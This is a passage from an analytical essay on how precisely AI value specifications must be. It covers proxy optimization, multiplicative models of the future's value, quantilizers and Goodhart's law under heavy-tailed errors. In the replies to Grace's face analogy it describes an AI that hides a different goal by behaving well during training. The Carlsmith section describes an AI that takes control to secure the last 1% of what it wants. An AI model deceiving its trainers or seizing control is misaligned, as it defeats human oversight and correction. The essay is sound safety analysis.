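Optimizing the incomplete proxy moves the site through the best possible state (if each pair moves together) and then leaves it worse off than it started. The final state still has 71% of the maximum utility. Pushing diversity below zero would use up resources here instead of freeing them, so the robot stops at zero. The theorem doesn't apply to the last row, because it covers only proxies that leave something out. In this example, getting every weight wrong by 10% lowers utility by only half a percent.

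Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. In one, the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot preserve many things that nobody has listed.

In the other, the person regularly replaces the proxy or switches the robot off. If the robot might ruin an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. If it never wastes resources, the person can name the attributes for which an extra unit of resources currently adds the most utility. Small improvements in that proxy also raise the person's utility, and the person can choose a new proxy before the robot optimizes the old one too far. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't stop them from changing the proxy.

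With both remedies together, the proxy needs to include only two attributes at a time, the one where extra resources add the most utility and the one where they add the least. The robot trades one off against the other, holds everything else fixed, and waits for the next pair. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best possible state if the person's utility has diminishing returns and the resource limits are similarly well behaved. The content site reaches that state in two rounds, first balancing revenue against well-being and then engagement against diversity. A very short specification can therefore be good enough if someone keeps replacing it, because later versions supply the missing bits.

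### Do goods add up or multiply?

The value lost by omitting one good also depends on how goods combine. Suppose a good future needs 20 things, each scored from 0 (absent) to 1 (as good as possible). If all the others score 1, losing one thing reduces the future's value by a twentieth when that value is the average of the scores, and to zero when it is their product.

Yudkowsky's remark that only some single losses destroy all value suggests a mixture. For example, two critical things, such as consciousness and variety, might each multiply the average of the other 18:

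| What goes wrong | Value if all 20 add up | Value if all 20 multiply | Value if 2 multiply and 18 add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary thing is missing | 95% | 0% | 94% |
| Consciousness is missing | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Everything scores 0.99 | 99% | 82% | 97% |
| Everything scores 0.9 | 90% | 12% | 73% |

Small errors also do more damage when scores are multiplied rather than added. To keep 90% of the value, each score has to be 0.9 if the scores are added, but about 0.995 if they are multiplied. The permitted error is then 19 times smaller. If the score falls in proportion to the error, this takes about 4 more bits per thing, or 85 more in all. Value that multiplies is therefore very sensitive to errors, but it doesn't take many bits to specify once the list is known.

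Yudkowsky's cases are some evidence that values multiply rather than add. If variety were one of 20 equally weighted values that add up, a mind that replayed one excellent experience forever could achieve 95% of the possible value, which most people would probably find absurd. But the location of the cliffs depends on whose values are the standard, since someone who thinks that only pleasure matters might not object to the repetition, or to the imaginary friends and discoveries.

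### A narrow target for the future

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply the multiplicative picture to the whole future in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). Unlike most people who write about fragility, they state their tolerance. They assign a value of 1 to a "best feasible" future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and 0 to near-term extinction. A future has a value of 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between those two. They call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5 and a "eutopia" if it is above 0.9. They then ask how common such futures would be if humanity survived but nobody made a serious effort to bring about the best outcome.

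Their test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live happy, free and peaceful lives on a restored Earth or beyond it. They argue that even this future could lose most of the achievable value, perhaps without its inhabitants noticing. It might leave billions of galaxies empty, treat digital minds as property, or give those minds votes and end up abandoning whatever is distinctively valuable about humans. Rich human lives could be a huge waste of resources if happiness is all that matters, because the same resources might have supported simple, blissful machines, but a universe full of such machines could be the waste if other things matter too. For many of these questions, no option is safe on every reasonable moral view.

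In MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy model, the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the average future is worth only 1/32, or about 0.03. Even a future better than three-quarters of the others is worth just 0.034. They put the best feasible future at 0.48, which is the 99.9th percentile, but they define it as the 99.99th, which is about 0.64. With that correction, a mostly great future must be worth at least 0.32, and only about one future in 160 is.

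Picking out one future in 160 takes about 7 bits. The best feasible future is defined so that one future in 10,000 is at least that good, so picking out a mostly great future from the same distribution never takes more than about 13 bits, however many factors are added. A narrow target can require little steering, as long as the people steering know which futures are good. Finding that out might take far more information. One reader asked whether anything important happens in the best 0.01% of futures. If it does, a higher standard would be appropriate and would take more bits.

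MacAskill and Moorhouse have a second argument, which doesn't depend on multiplication. They sort moral views by how value grows with resources:

| Moral view | What a mostly great future requires |
|---|---|
| Value grows in proportion to resources | Almost all reachable resources, in nearly their best possible use |
| The value of the whole universe has an upper limit | The same in practice, because humanity's share of a vast universe is tiny |
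| Humanity's contribution has a low upper limit, and good and bad things count separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere |
| Humanity's contribution has a low upper limit, and bad things are subtracted from good ones first | Much less |

If value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Suppose instead that good and bad things count separately, each up to a limit, and that one star system of good things is enough to get halfway to the limit on goodness. By symmetry, one star system of bad things gets halfway to the limit on badness. A civilization spread over 10²² stars would therefore fall short if even one part in 10²² of it were bad.

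Only the view in the last row makes a mostly great future easy to reach, and MacAskill and Moorhouse find it implausible. It implies that if good and bad things nearly cancel out over millions of galaxies, adding one pleasant solar system could turn a future as bad as extinction into a mostly great one. The view might also favour extinction, because very bad futures could be far worse than good ones are good.

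MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their conclusion is counterintuitive. Most people would rather have the common-sense utopia for certain than a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. They think this intuition is mistaken. Someone who trusts it more than the case against the last view could reason in the other direction and conclude that the tolerance is fairly generous. The essay also leaves open whether people will aim for the narrow target and hit it.

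### Replies to the multiplicative model

*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025; finm is Moorhouse's username) is a forum post summarizing the essay. In one of the replies, Carl Shulman argued that if value is the product of very many factors, any attempt to improve the future will still leave most of them wrong. Going from 10⁻¹⁰ of the optimum to 10⁻⁹ is a tenfold improvement but still an extreme failure. He thinks there is more to gain by protecting futures that would otherwise go well.

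MacAskill answered that this is right for 100 factors but perhaps not for five. One could also focus on cases where society has all but one factor right, or improve all the factors together. Moorhouse added that making the factors more correlated raises the expected value of the future even if no single factor improves on average. In the five-factor model, if all the factors always had the same value, the average future would be worth 1/6 instead of 1/32.

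*No Easy Eutopia* also limits every factor to between 0 and 1, so no future can be worse than extinction. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* calls this a major mistake, because humanity could spread suffering wildlife across the universe or mistreat digital minds on a vast scale. This is the same issue as how far y could fall in the example with two goods. Simply allowing negative factors wouldn't fix the model, because two of them would multiply to a positive value.

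In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future worth only 10⁻⁵ of the best feasible one need not be barren. A common-sense utopia, meaning our own world with all the harm and pain removed, might achieve just a tiny fraction of what a great future could. His claim therefore differs from Yudkowsky's, which is about futures so dull that nobody would mourn their loss. People would mourn the loss of the common-sense utopia, even if its value is negligible compared with the best use of 20 billion galaxies.

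### Grace's comparison with faces

Katja Grace, whose doubts started the exchange between Turner and Wentworth, thinks the standard examples involve the wrong kind of mistake. In them, somebody writes down what people value and forgets an item such as boredom or consciousness. Grace compares this to describing a face and forgetting to mention the nostrils. A machine learning system trained on many pictures of faces learns about nostrils from the pictures, so nobody has to remember to list them. What it learns will probably be imperfect too, but the faces it produces mostly look very much like faces.

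Grace could accept that value has cliffs, where a small error in the specification loses most of the value, and still hold that learned specifications rarely contain such errors. In the example with 20 things, a learned specification might be more like everything scoring 0.99 than like one thing scoring 0. Even if the scores are simply multiplied together, 82% of the value then remains. Yudkowsky also favours learning. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) recommends that an AI learn human values in detail and inherit from them, as a basis for further reflection.

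The comparison works well for some of Yudkowsky's cases. Novels and diaries are full of people who get bored, and who want real friends rather than the feeling of having them, so a system that learns from human writing would be unlikely to miss these values. The comparison works less well for the questions that MacAskill and Moorhouse raise, such as what society owes to digital minds or how many people should exist, because people have written much less about them and give conflicting answers.

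Grace also objects that the examples assume an AI that suddenly takes over with its values fixed forever. If AI gains influence gradually and people can still modify it, the outcome depends on how quickly its errors push the world off course and how quickly people correct them. Companies and political contests already pursue goals that differ from most people's, while laws and social pressure keep them roughly in line. Grace finds this fairly alarming but doesn't think imperfect AI would obviously be worse. Even if its values did become permanent, the result might be a wondrous utopia, though not the best possible one. Grace (2022) returned to her doubts in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence.

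One reply to Grace's comparison is that generating a face and optimizing for one are different tasks. A generator produces a face typical of those it learned from, whereas an optimizer looks for whatever scores highest, such as the most cat-like image. Someone who wants an outstanding essay doesn't want the most typical one. The comparison is therefore stronger for an AI that mostly imitates people than for one that searches hard for the highest score.

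Another reply is that an AI might deceive its trainers. Training can keep an AI's goals close to the intended ones only if differences show up in its behaviour. An AI that already had a different goal and knew it was in training might behave well to avoid being changed. Training would then have nothing to correct, and the goal could be completely different from human values instead of slightly off. This problem doesn't arise with generated faces, because an image generator has nothing to gain from hiding its mistakes.

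Other critics doubt that the data contains the answer. To learn values from what people do, a system must assume which actions were mistakes, and different assumptions lead to different verdicts on difficult moral questions. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply to Grace's longer list as a whole. They argue that existing work already answers some of her points and that the others no longer apply if the case for risk is stated slightly differently.

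The objection about hard optimization seems the most serious for Grace's comparison, since it applies even to an honest system with good data. If it is right, small errors may be enough to cause a large loss when a system optimizes hard enough, but it gives no reason to think that learned errors look like missing nostrils.

### Fragility and reflection

An AI's values might also change as it thinks about them, and so might ours. Carlsmith separates two claims that are easy to run together:

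- **Value fragility:** if two agents have slightly different values after reflection, a future that one of them optimizes very intensely will be quite low in value for the other.
- **Extremely non-convergent reflection:** if two agents start with slightly different desires and convictions, reflection will leave them with at least somewhat different values.

Either claim can be true without the other, and they have different consequences for the precision that an AI's starting values need:

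| | Reflection removes small differences | Reflection leaves small differences |
|---|---|---|
| Value is fragile | Roughly right starting values are enough, if the AI reflects as people would | Starting values must be almost exact |
| Value is not fragile | Roughly right starting values are enough | Roughly right starting values are enough |

If value is fragile but reflection removes small differences, the tolerance is close to zero for the values the AI finally acts on and much larger for those it starts with. The specification then also has to make the AI reflect in the right way. This may be partly why Yudkowsky says that the future must inherit people's morals and their "metamorals", the standards they use to revise those morals.

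Carlsmith also questions how much we can learn from the usual examples about slight differences in values. An AI that wants only paperclips, for instance, has values nothing like ours. A closer case would be an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has a slightly odd idea of what each of these means. It's much less clear how hard such an AI would have to optimize before its actions became unacceptable.

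Many people expect fragility to matter less if power is spread across many agents. Carlsmith shares some of this intuition but hasn't found a strong argument for it. If none of the agents has your values, a universe divided between makers of paperclips, staples and thumbtacks may be no better for you than one full of paperclips.

Fragility also applies in both directions. If people would find the AI's ideal future nearly worthless, the AI may think the same of theirs, which gives it more reason to try to take control. Even without fragility, Carlsmith notes, an AI that expected to get 99% of what it wanted from a future run by people might still take over for the last 1% if doing so were easy enough. Value fragility bears most directly on how good the future would be after a takeover.

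### Complexity without fragility, and fragility without complexity

Preferences can be like the digital photograph, which takes many bits but tolerates errors. Suppose someone loves 10,000 of the 10 million recordings in a music catalogue, and no pattern connects them. An exact list of the recordings takes about 114,000 bits. But if any one of them is enough for a pleasant evening, a friend needs only about 10 bits to choose one, because one in every thousand recordings in the catalogue is on the list.

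A diner who has a severe peanut allergy but happily eats anything else has preferences more like the phone number. "No peanuts" describes them completely, but a cook who isn't told this might kill the diner.

The pessimistic argument about AI depends on human values being both complex and fragile, and on the fragility being in the parts that take many bits to describe. Yudkowsky can name each of his critical dimensions in a few words. If naming them were enough, the fragile part of human values would take few bits to describe, however many the rest took. He says that the short English words for what makes a future good conceal a lot of detail. The example of the digits of pi supports this, since "never repeat anything" clearly doesn't capture what people want from novelty. It is unclear how much of that detail would cause a large loss if it were slightly wrong, and how much matters as little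 as the exact colour of a street sign.

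## A worked example with 1,000 considerations

Nobody can yet say how much of the detail in human values is critical, but we can calculate it exactly for an invented world. The two invented worlds below each have 1,000 considerations, and their numbers don't estimate anything about real human values. In the first world, small errors cause small losses. In the second, leaving out one necessary thing destroys all the value.

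### A world that forgives errors

Suppose each consideration has a weight, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A negative weight means that less of the thing is better. An optimizer chooses how far to push each consideration up or down, and the value of the result is the sum of each push times its true weight. The optimizer's effort is limited, so the squares of the pushes must add up to 1. This amounts to picking a direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions and moving a fixed distance.

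The share of the best achievable value that it secures follows in five steps:

1. The best direction is that of the true weights themselves. It yields a value equal to the length of the list of weights, which is about √1000, or 31.6.
2. An optimizer with a proxy moves in the direction of the proxy's weights. It secures a share of the best value equal to the cosine of the angle between the two directions.
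3. By the Gaussian formula, b bits per weight can bring the average squared error down to D = 2^(−2b).
4. In the code that achieves this, the errors are uncorrelated with the proxy's weights. The proxy and the error are then the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, and the true weights are the longest side. The squared lengths are about 1000(1 − D), 1000D and 1000.
5. The cosine of the angle is therefore √(1 − D), so

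share = √(1 − 2^(−2b)).

Turned round, this gives a total of 500 × log₂(1/(1 − share²)) bits for all 1,000 weights. (Arumugam and colleagues call the smallest distortion for a given number of bits the distortion-rate function, which is the rate-distortion function read in the other direction.)

| Share of the best value | Bits per weight | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.21 | 208 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 737 |
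| 90% | 1.20 | 1,198 |
| 99% | 2.83 | 2,826 |
| 99.9% | 4.48 | 4,483 |

No code can secure a larger share on average. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), a paper on compressing the lists of numbers that AI systems store, proves that b bits per number can't bring the squared error below 4^(−b) for a random direction, and a larger share would require a smaller error than that.

The simplest specification records only whether each consideration is good or bad, which takes 1,000 bits. The optimizer then pushes every consideration equally hard in the right direction and gets √(2/π), or about 80%, of the best value. *SAQ* (2025) reports that in a search method that keeps one bit per number, the match between a list and its one-bit version is also almost always close to 0.8. An ideal code could get 87% from the same 1,000 bits. Rounding each number separately, as Zandieh and colleagues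 do, gives about 94% with two bits per number, 98% with three and 99.5% with four.

In this world, the share also stays high when the proxy omits considerations. If it ignores 100 of the 1,000 and gets the rest exactly right, the share is √0.9, or about 95%. Ignoring half of them leaves 71%, the same as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content site, where the proxy left out two of the four attributes. Getting the sign of one weight wrong lowers the share by only 0.2% on average.

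The shares in the table are averages. Guaranteeing any one of them for every possible set of weights would take fewer than 20 extra bits, whereas a guarantee took far more in the example with 100 yes-or-no questions. *On some covering problems in geometry* (2014) gives a bound on how many equal round patches it takes to cover a high-dimensional sphere, and the figure of 20 bits follows from that bound for 1,000 dimensions.

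### A world that doesn't

Now suppose 20 of the 1,000 candidates are necessary ingredients of a good outcome and the other 980 are harmless but useless. Every set of 20 is equally likely to be the right one. The optimizer divides its resources equally among the candidates the specification names. If even one necessary ingredient gets nothing, the outcome is worthless. Vitamins are a rough analogy, since plenty of vitamin D can't make up for a lack of vitamin C.

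There are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 candidates from 1,000, so naming the right set takes about 138 bits. Naming 19 of the 20 takes about 132 bits and yields nothing. It would be better to use the 132 bits to guess a complete set of 20, though the chance of getting the right one is at most about one in 62.

| Bits in the specification | Share secured in the forgiving world | Best chance of any value in the unforgiving world |
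|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Practically none |
| 100 | 36% | 1 in 268 billion |
| 132 | 41% | 1 in 62 |
| 137 | 42% | About 1 in 2 |
| 138 | 42% | Certain |
| 1,198 | 90% | Certain |

(The last column assumes that the specification names exactly 20 candidates.)

Satisfying the fragile values perfectly takes fewer bits than half satisfying the robust ones. Someone who knew only the bit totals, 138 for one world and thousands for the other, would probably worry about the wrong one. Fragility appears as a steep section of the curve, where the last few bits make nearly all the difference. The total number of bits depends on how many alternatives there are. If 500 of the 1,000 candidates were necessary, naming them would take about 995 bits, but leaving one out would be no worse than before.

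In the robust world, getting the loss very low takes many bits. Cutting it from 10% to 1% takes about 1,630 more bits, and cutting it from 1% to 0.1% takes about a further 1,660. Securing 99.9% of the value takes over 20 times as many bits as securing half of it, whereas in the unforgiving world both take the same number.

### Naming too much on purpose

A doctor who can't tell which vitamin a patient lacks can prescribe a multivitamin. In the same way, a specification for the unforgiving world could name 100 candidates that include the necessary 20. This takes fewer bits, which is perhaps surprising for a longer list, because many different sets of 20 can share the same list of 100:

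1. There are 3.4 × 10⁴¹ possible sets of 20 necessary ingredients.
2. Any list of 100 candidates contains about 5.4 × 10²⁰ sets of 20.
3. So it takes at least 6.3 × 10²⁰ different lists to make sure that every possible set is inside one of them.
4. Picking out one of that many lists takes about 69 bits.

Mathematicians call such a collection of lists a covering design. Gordon, Kuperberg and colleagues give the same counting argument in *Asymptotically optimal covering designs* and note that it is almost exact when the candidates vastly outnumber the items on each list. For 1,000 candidates, the true minimum could be a little higher. The upper limit on this minimum that Steinke and Steinke (2025) give in *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* comes to 74.7 bits here. One can reach it by drawing about 3 × 10²² lists at random, which covers nearly every set, and then adding one list for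 each set missed.

Nobody could write out or search that many lists, but a cruder method still saves many bits. We can divide the 1,000 candidates into 200 groups of five and name 20 groups that together contain every necessary candidate. This specification also covers 100 candidates and takes about 90 bits.

Here is how the minimum falls as the list grows, along with what each necessary ingredient receives:

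| Candidates named | Minimum bits | Resources per ingredient, compared with an exact list |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 138 | 100% |
| 50 | 93 to 98 | 40% |
| 100 | 69 to 75 | 20% |
| 200 | 48 to 54 | 10% |
| 500 | 20 to 27 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2% |

Computer scientists make the same trade when they build filters, compact data structures that record which items belong to a set. A filter never misses a member, but it wrongly accepts a small share ε of everything else. Storing n items this way takes at least n × log₂(1/ε) bits. *Fingerprint Filters Are Optimal* (Kuszmaul, Liang and Zhou, 2025) traces this minimum to the late 1970s, and *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership* (2008) proves it by the counting argument above. When the candidates vastly outnumber the members, the minimum doesn't depend on exactly how many candidates there are. Naming 20 necessary ingredients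 exactly takes about 338 bits if there are a million candidates and 537 if there are a billion. A list that wrongly includes a tenth of the candidates takes about 66 bits in both cases. However, with a million candidates that list would have about 100,000 entries, so each necessary ingredient would receive about one five-thousandth of what an exact list would give it.

Kuszmaul and colleagues also prove that, when ε is small, a filter that lets people add and remove items later needs about 1.44 extra bits per item. A specification that has to be updated as values change might need a similar number of extra bits.

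### When the price is small

With 100 named candidates, each necessary ingredient receives a fifth of what it would get from an exact list of 20. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, so each ingredient receives 1 unit instead of 5. The loss depends on how much an ingredient contributes when it receives less. The table shows the remaining value as a percentage of what an exact list would achieve. In the two middle columns, the worst-supplied ingredient determines the value. In the last column, the value is the product of all 20 contributions.

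| What an ingredient contributes | 100 units | 1,000 units | 1,000 units, contributions multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its amount | 20% | 20% | About 10⁻¹²% |
| The square root of its amount | 45% | 45% | 0.00001% |
| 1 − 2^(−amount) | 52% | 99.9% | 98% |
| Everything from 2 units up, nothing below | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Over-inclusion loses little value when the returns level off completely and the budget is big enough to reach the level part. With the third rule and 10,000 units, the optimizer could give 10 units to each of the 1,000 candidates and get 99.9% of the value from a specification with no bits. Diminishing returns alone don't keep the loss small. With the square root, over-inclusion loses 55% of the value however large the budget is, and almost all of it if the contributions multiply.

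How much over-inclusion would help with real values therefore depends partly on the moral views that MacAskill and Moorhouse compare. If value grows in proportion to resources, spreading them five times thinner loses 80% of the value, however large the universe is. If a modest amount of each good thing is enough, a rich civilization could also provide many things that turn out not to matter without losing much value.

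Over-inclusion is also safe only if the extra candidates are harmless. Suppose ten of the 980 others would ruin the outcome. A list with 80 randomly chosen extras would include at least one of them about 57% of the time. The main danger is a harmful candidate that nobody recognizes. If the person writing the specification knows which ten to avoid, excluding them raises the lower limit by only about one bit, because many of the possible lists already leave them out.

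Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose something similar for limiting what a powerful AI does to the world. Defining everything that people care about is hard, so they suggest describing the world with millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night sky at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They would penalize the AI if switching it on makes much difference to the expected values of these measurements. Few of the measurements matter in themselves, but they hope an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them. Another version uses a large set of utility functions, broad enough to include roughly what people might care about, and penalizes the AI if its existence makes much difference to any of them.

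Such a list would be enormous, but it would contain few bits about human values, because someone could write most of it without knowing what people want. However, an AI that disturbs almost nothing also achieves almost nothing, and Armstrong and Levinstein spend much of the paper on ways to allow the intended effects. The toy world's bit counts don't apply to their lists, because their lists specify what to leave as it is, while the toy world's lists specify what to provide.

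### Assumptions behind the numbers

Changing almost any feature of the two worlds can change the totals a great deal:

- The considerations are independent. If all 1,000 weights depended in a known way on just 10 underlying ones, securing 90% of the value would take roughly 12 bits instead of 1,198. If the necessary ingredients always came as one of 50 known groups of 20, naming the right group would take about 6 bits instead of 138.
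- The specification starts from ignorance. With weights that average 0, a guess is as likely to be harmful as helpful. If they averaged 1 with the same spread, treating every consideration as equally good would secure 71% of the value for no bits.
- Everyone already has the list of candidates and understands each item on it. If each necessary ingredient needed its own 1,000-byte definition, defining 20 would take 160,000 bits and defining 100 would take 800,000. Over-inclusion would then make the specification longer, so it saves bits only when the optimizer already has the concepts.
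- The budget has a particular shape. In the forgiving world, the limit on the sum of squares makes it increasingly expensive to push any one consideration further, so the optimizer has to attend to all of them. If the sizes of the pushes had to add up to 1 instead, the best plan would be to put everything into the consideration with the largest weight. Naming that consideration and its sign takes 11 bits and secures 100% of the achievable value, though the weights themselves are exactly as complex as before.

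## How hard the specification is optimized

In both invented worlds, the optimizer achieves the highest score possible under its specification. Weaker optimizers consider fewer options, and a specification that is accurate enough for them may be far too inaccurate for a strong one.

The earlier example with a million options, where the proxy is wrong about only one and rates that worthless option highest, can illustrate this. Suppose the true values run evenly from 0 to 100, and an optimizer draws some of the options at random and takes the one with the highest rating:

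| Options examined | Bits of selection | Chance of finding the misrated option | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in a million | 50 |
| 32 | 5 | 1 in 31,000 | 97.0 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1 in 980 | 99.8 |
| 32,768 | 15 | 1 in 31 | 96.7 |
| 524,288 | 19 | 1 in 2 | 47.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | Certain | 0 |

The proxy is the same in every row. Searching more options helps up to about 1,000, because the best one found keeps getting slightly better. After that, the growing risk of choosing the misrated option outweighs the improvement. If every error were small, the 2ε bound would limit the loss however hard the proxy was optimized. Optimization strength matters when the typical error is small but a few errors are large.

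The second column measures optimization strength. Choosing from the top fraction q of the options is log₂(1/q) bits of selection, so choosing the best of 1,024 is ten bits. Researchers often use the KL divergence, which measures how far an optimizer's choices are from those it would have made without optimizing. It is exactly ten bits for a random choice from the top 1/1,024 of options, but about 8.6 bits for the best of 1,024 random draws, because the best draw isn't always in the top 1/1,024.

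Bits of selection measure how extreme a choice the optimizer makes. They are separate from a specification's rate, which is how many bits it conveys about the true values. An optimizer can apply a hundred bits of selection to a proxy that carries almost no information about what people want.

### Taylor's limit on hidden costs

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an AI that limits its own selection, which she called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. The quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely the human would be to take them. It ranks these by the proxy and picks at random from the top share q. The limit on the harm it can do follows in four steps:

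1. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution.
2. The quantilizer drops everything outside the top share q and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. No action's probability rises above γ(a)/q.
3. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning any harm that the proxy leaves out. It is zero or more.
4. The expected hidden cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost. No probability has grown by more than a factor of 1/q, so the sum hasn't either.

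Choosing from the top 10% therefore multiplies the expected hidden cost by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% multiplies it by at most 100. In general, b bits of selection multiply it by at most 2ᵇ. Each added bit can double the expected hidden cost, so to keep the same guarantee, a designer has to halve the average hidden cost of the trusted actions.

In the example with a million options, the one misrated option adds about 0.0001 points to the average error. Ten bits of selection can raise the average error to at most about 0.1 points, and 20 bits can raise it to about 100, the misrated option's full error. The harm actually doubles with each bit here because the harmful option has the highest rating. If hidden harm were unrelated to ratings, selection wouldn't increase it.

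MIRI notes that no other strategy with the same limit on cost scores higher on the proxy. A rule that made some action more than 1/q times as likely as before would exceed the limit if all of the hidden cost came from that action.

The limit also suggests how hard to optimize a given proxy. Suppose that the trusted actions have ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100 and an average hidden cost of k. The top share q has an average rating of 100 − 50q, so the true value is at least 100 − 50q − k/q on average. This guarantee is highest when q = √(k/50):

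| Average hidden cost of trusted actions | Best share to choose from | Bits of selection | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 1.2 | 55 |
| 1 | 14% | 2.8 | 86 |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 4.5 | 95.5 |
| 0.01 | 1.4% | 6.1 | 98.6 |

Reducing the hidden harm to a quarter of its previous level justifies one more bit of selection. If the single best action is rare enough under the trusted distribution, choosing it comes with no guarantee.

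### What the guarantee gives up

Quantilizers are poorly suited to very ambitious tasks. If only one plan in a billion that people might try would cure some disease, a quantilizer needs about 30 bits of optimization to have a good chance of picking such a plan. The limit on hidden harm is then a billion times the average for plans people might try.

The guarantee also covers only a single decision, and MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose an AI writes a 1,000-word report and picks each word from the better half of the words a person might use next. At one bit per word, the report takes 1,000 bits of optimization, and the guarantee limits its hidden harm only to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times that of a human report. Choosing once among complete human reports would avoid this, but might be far too slow.

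A third problem is that human actions may have large hidden benefits as well as large hidden costs. The two might roughly cancel out in the trusted distribution. A quantilizer could then multiply the costs while dropping the actions that had the benefits. *when to use quantilization* works out which strategy has the best guarantee under different assumptions about what the proxy leaves out:

| What the proxy might leave out | Strategy with the best guarantee |
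|---|---|
| Losses of any size, but no gains | Quantilizing, or plain imitation if the proxy offers little improvement |
| Losses up to a fixed limit, and gains of any size | Full optimization or imitation, depending on the limit |
| Losses and gains of any size | Imitation only |

According to the post, the last row is the most realistic for a fully general, autonomous AI, because ordinary actions can have enormous consequences that nobody foresees. Which row fits narrower tasks is left open, to be settled by experiment. On this view, no amount of optimization above zero bits is safe for a general AI unless its designers know more about the errors in its proxy.

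### Light and heavy tails

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the law's effect depends on the tail of the distribution of errors in the measure, which is how quickly larger errors become rarer. They distinguish a weak form, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

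A quantity is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve falls. Wealth is heavy-tailed, but height isn't. Two strangers with a combined height of four metres are probably both tall, whereas if two strangers have a combined fortune of a billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it. Similarly, when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed and the true values aren't, an extremely high rating is probably nearly all error.

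The table compares errors that follow a normal distribution with errors that follow a heavy-tailed one (Student's t with three degrees of freedom). In both cases, the errors have a variance of 3 and are independent of the true values, which follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The optimizer picks at random from the options with the highest ratings.

| Bits of selection | Average true value, light-tailed errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
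|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 1.69 | 0.29 |
| 15 | 2.12 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.48 | 0.03 |

An engineer who tested both proxies with one bit of selection would prefer the heavy-tailed one.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. It treats the proxy as the sum of the true value V and an independent error X, and selects only options whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold. If V has no upper limit and the tail of X falls faster than any exponential, the average V of the selected options grows without limit. If X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger technical sense) and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average V returns to its value before selection. The paper calls this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, but by itself it means only that the optimization achieved nothing. It would be a catastrophe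 if the proxy also traded V away for something else, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about competing attributes.

Their main criticism is of the KL penalty on drifting from the original model. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach any average proxy score while its KL divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero. An error of a million points or more has a probability of about one in 10¹⁸ under the heavy-tailed distribution in the table. If the model raises that probability to one in a million, its average score rises by at least 1, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00004 bits. The divergence is so small because it is an average, and the model behaves normally the rest of the time. A quantilizer would need 40 bits to make the same change, because its limit applies to every action separately.

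Kwa and colleagues then looked at the tails of two real reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. Using the best example 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of about 19 bits. So these models seem to be light-tailed, which suggests that their errors are too. But a sample of 16,000 gives little evidence about events rarer than about one in 2¹⁴, and there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

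### When errors depend on the true value

Light tails aren't enough if the errors are related to the true values. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad options but makes moderately large, unbiased errors about those with a true value between −1 and 1. The highest ratings then go to mediocre options, because only they can be badly overrated. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value of the selected options approaches 0, but it should approach 1, because the best of the mediocre options need the smallest errors to get a very high rating. Either way, as selection gets stronger, the selected options end up no better than mediocre.

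Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the earlier theory to errors that depend on the true value. If both follow bell curves centred on 0, the options rated above a high threshold m have an average true value of about

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the true values, b the variance of the errors and c the covariance between them. They assume that a is larger than b, which makes the result positive, so the true value keeps rising with m. Among the selected options, the correlation between rating and true value falls to zero. They call this benign, since the options as a group are still getting better.

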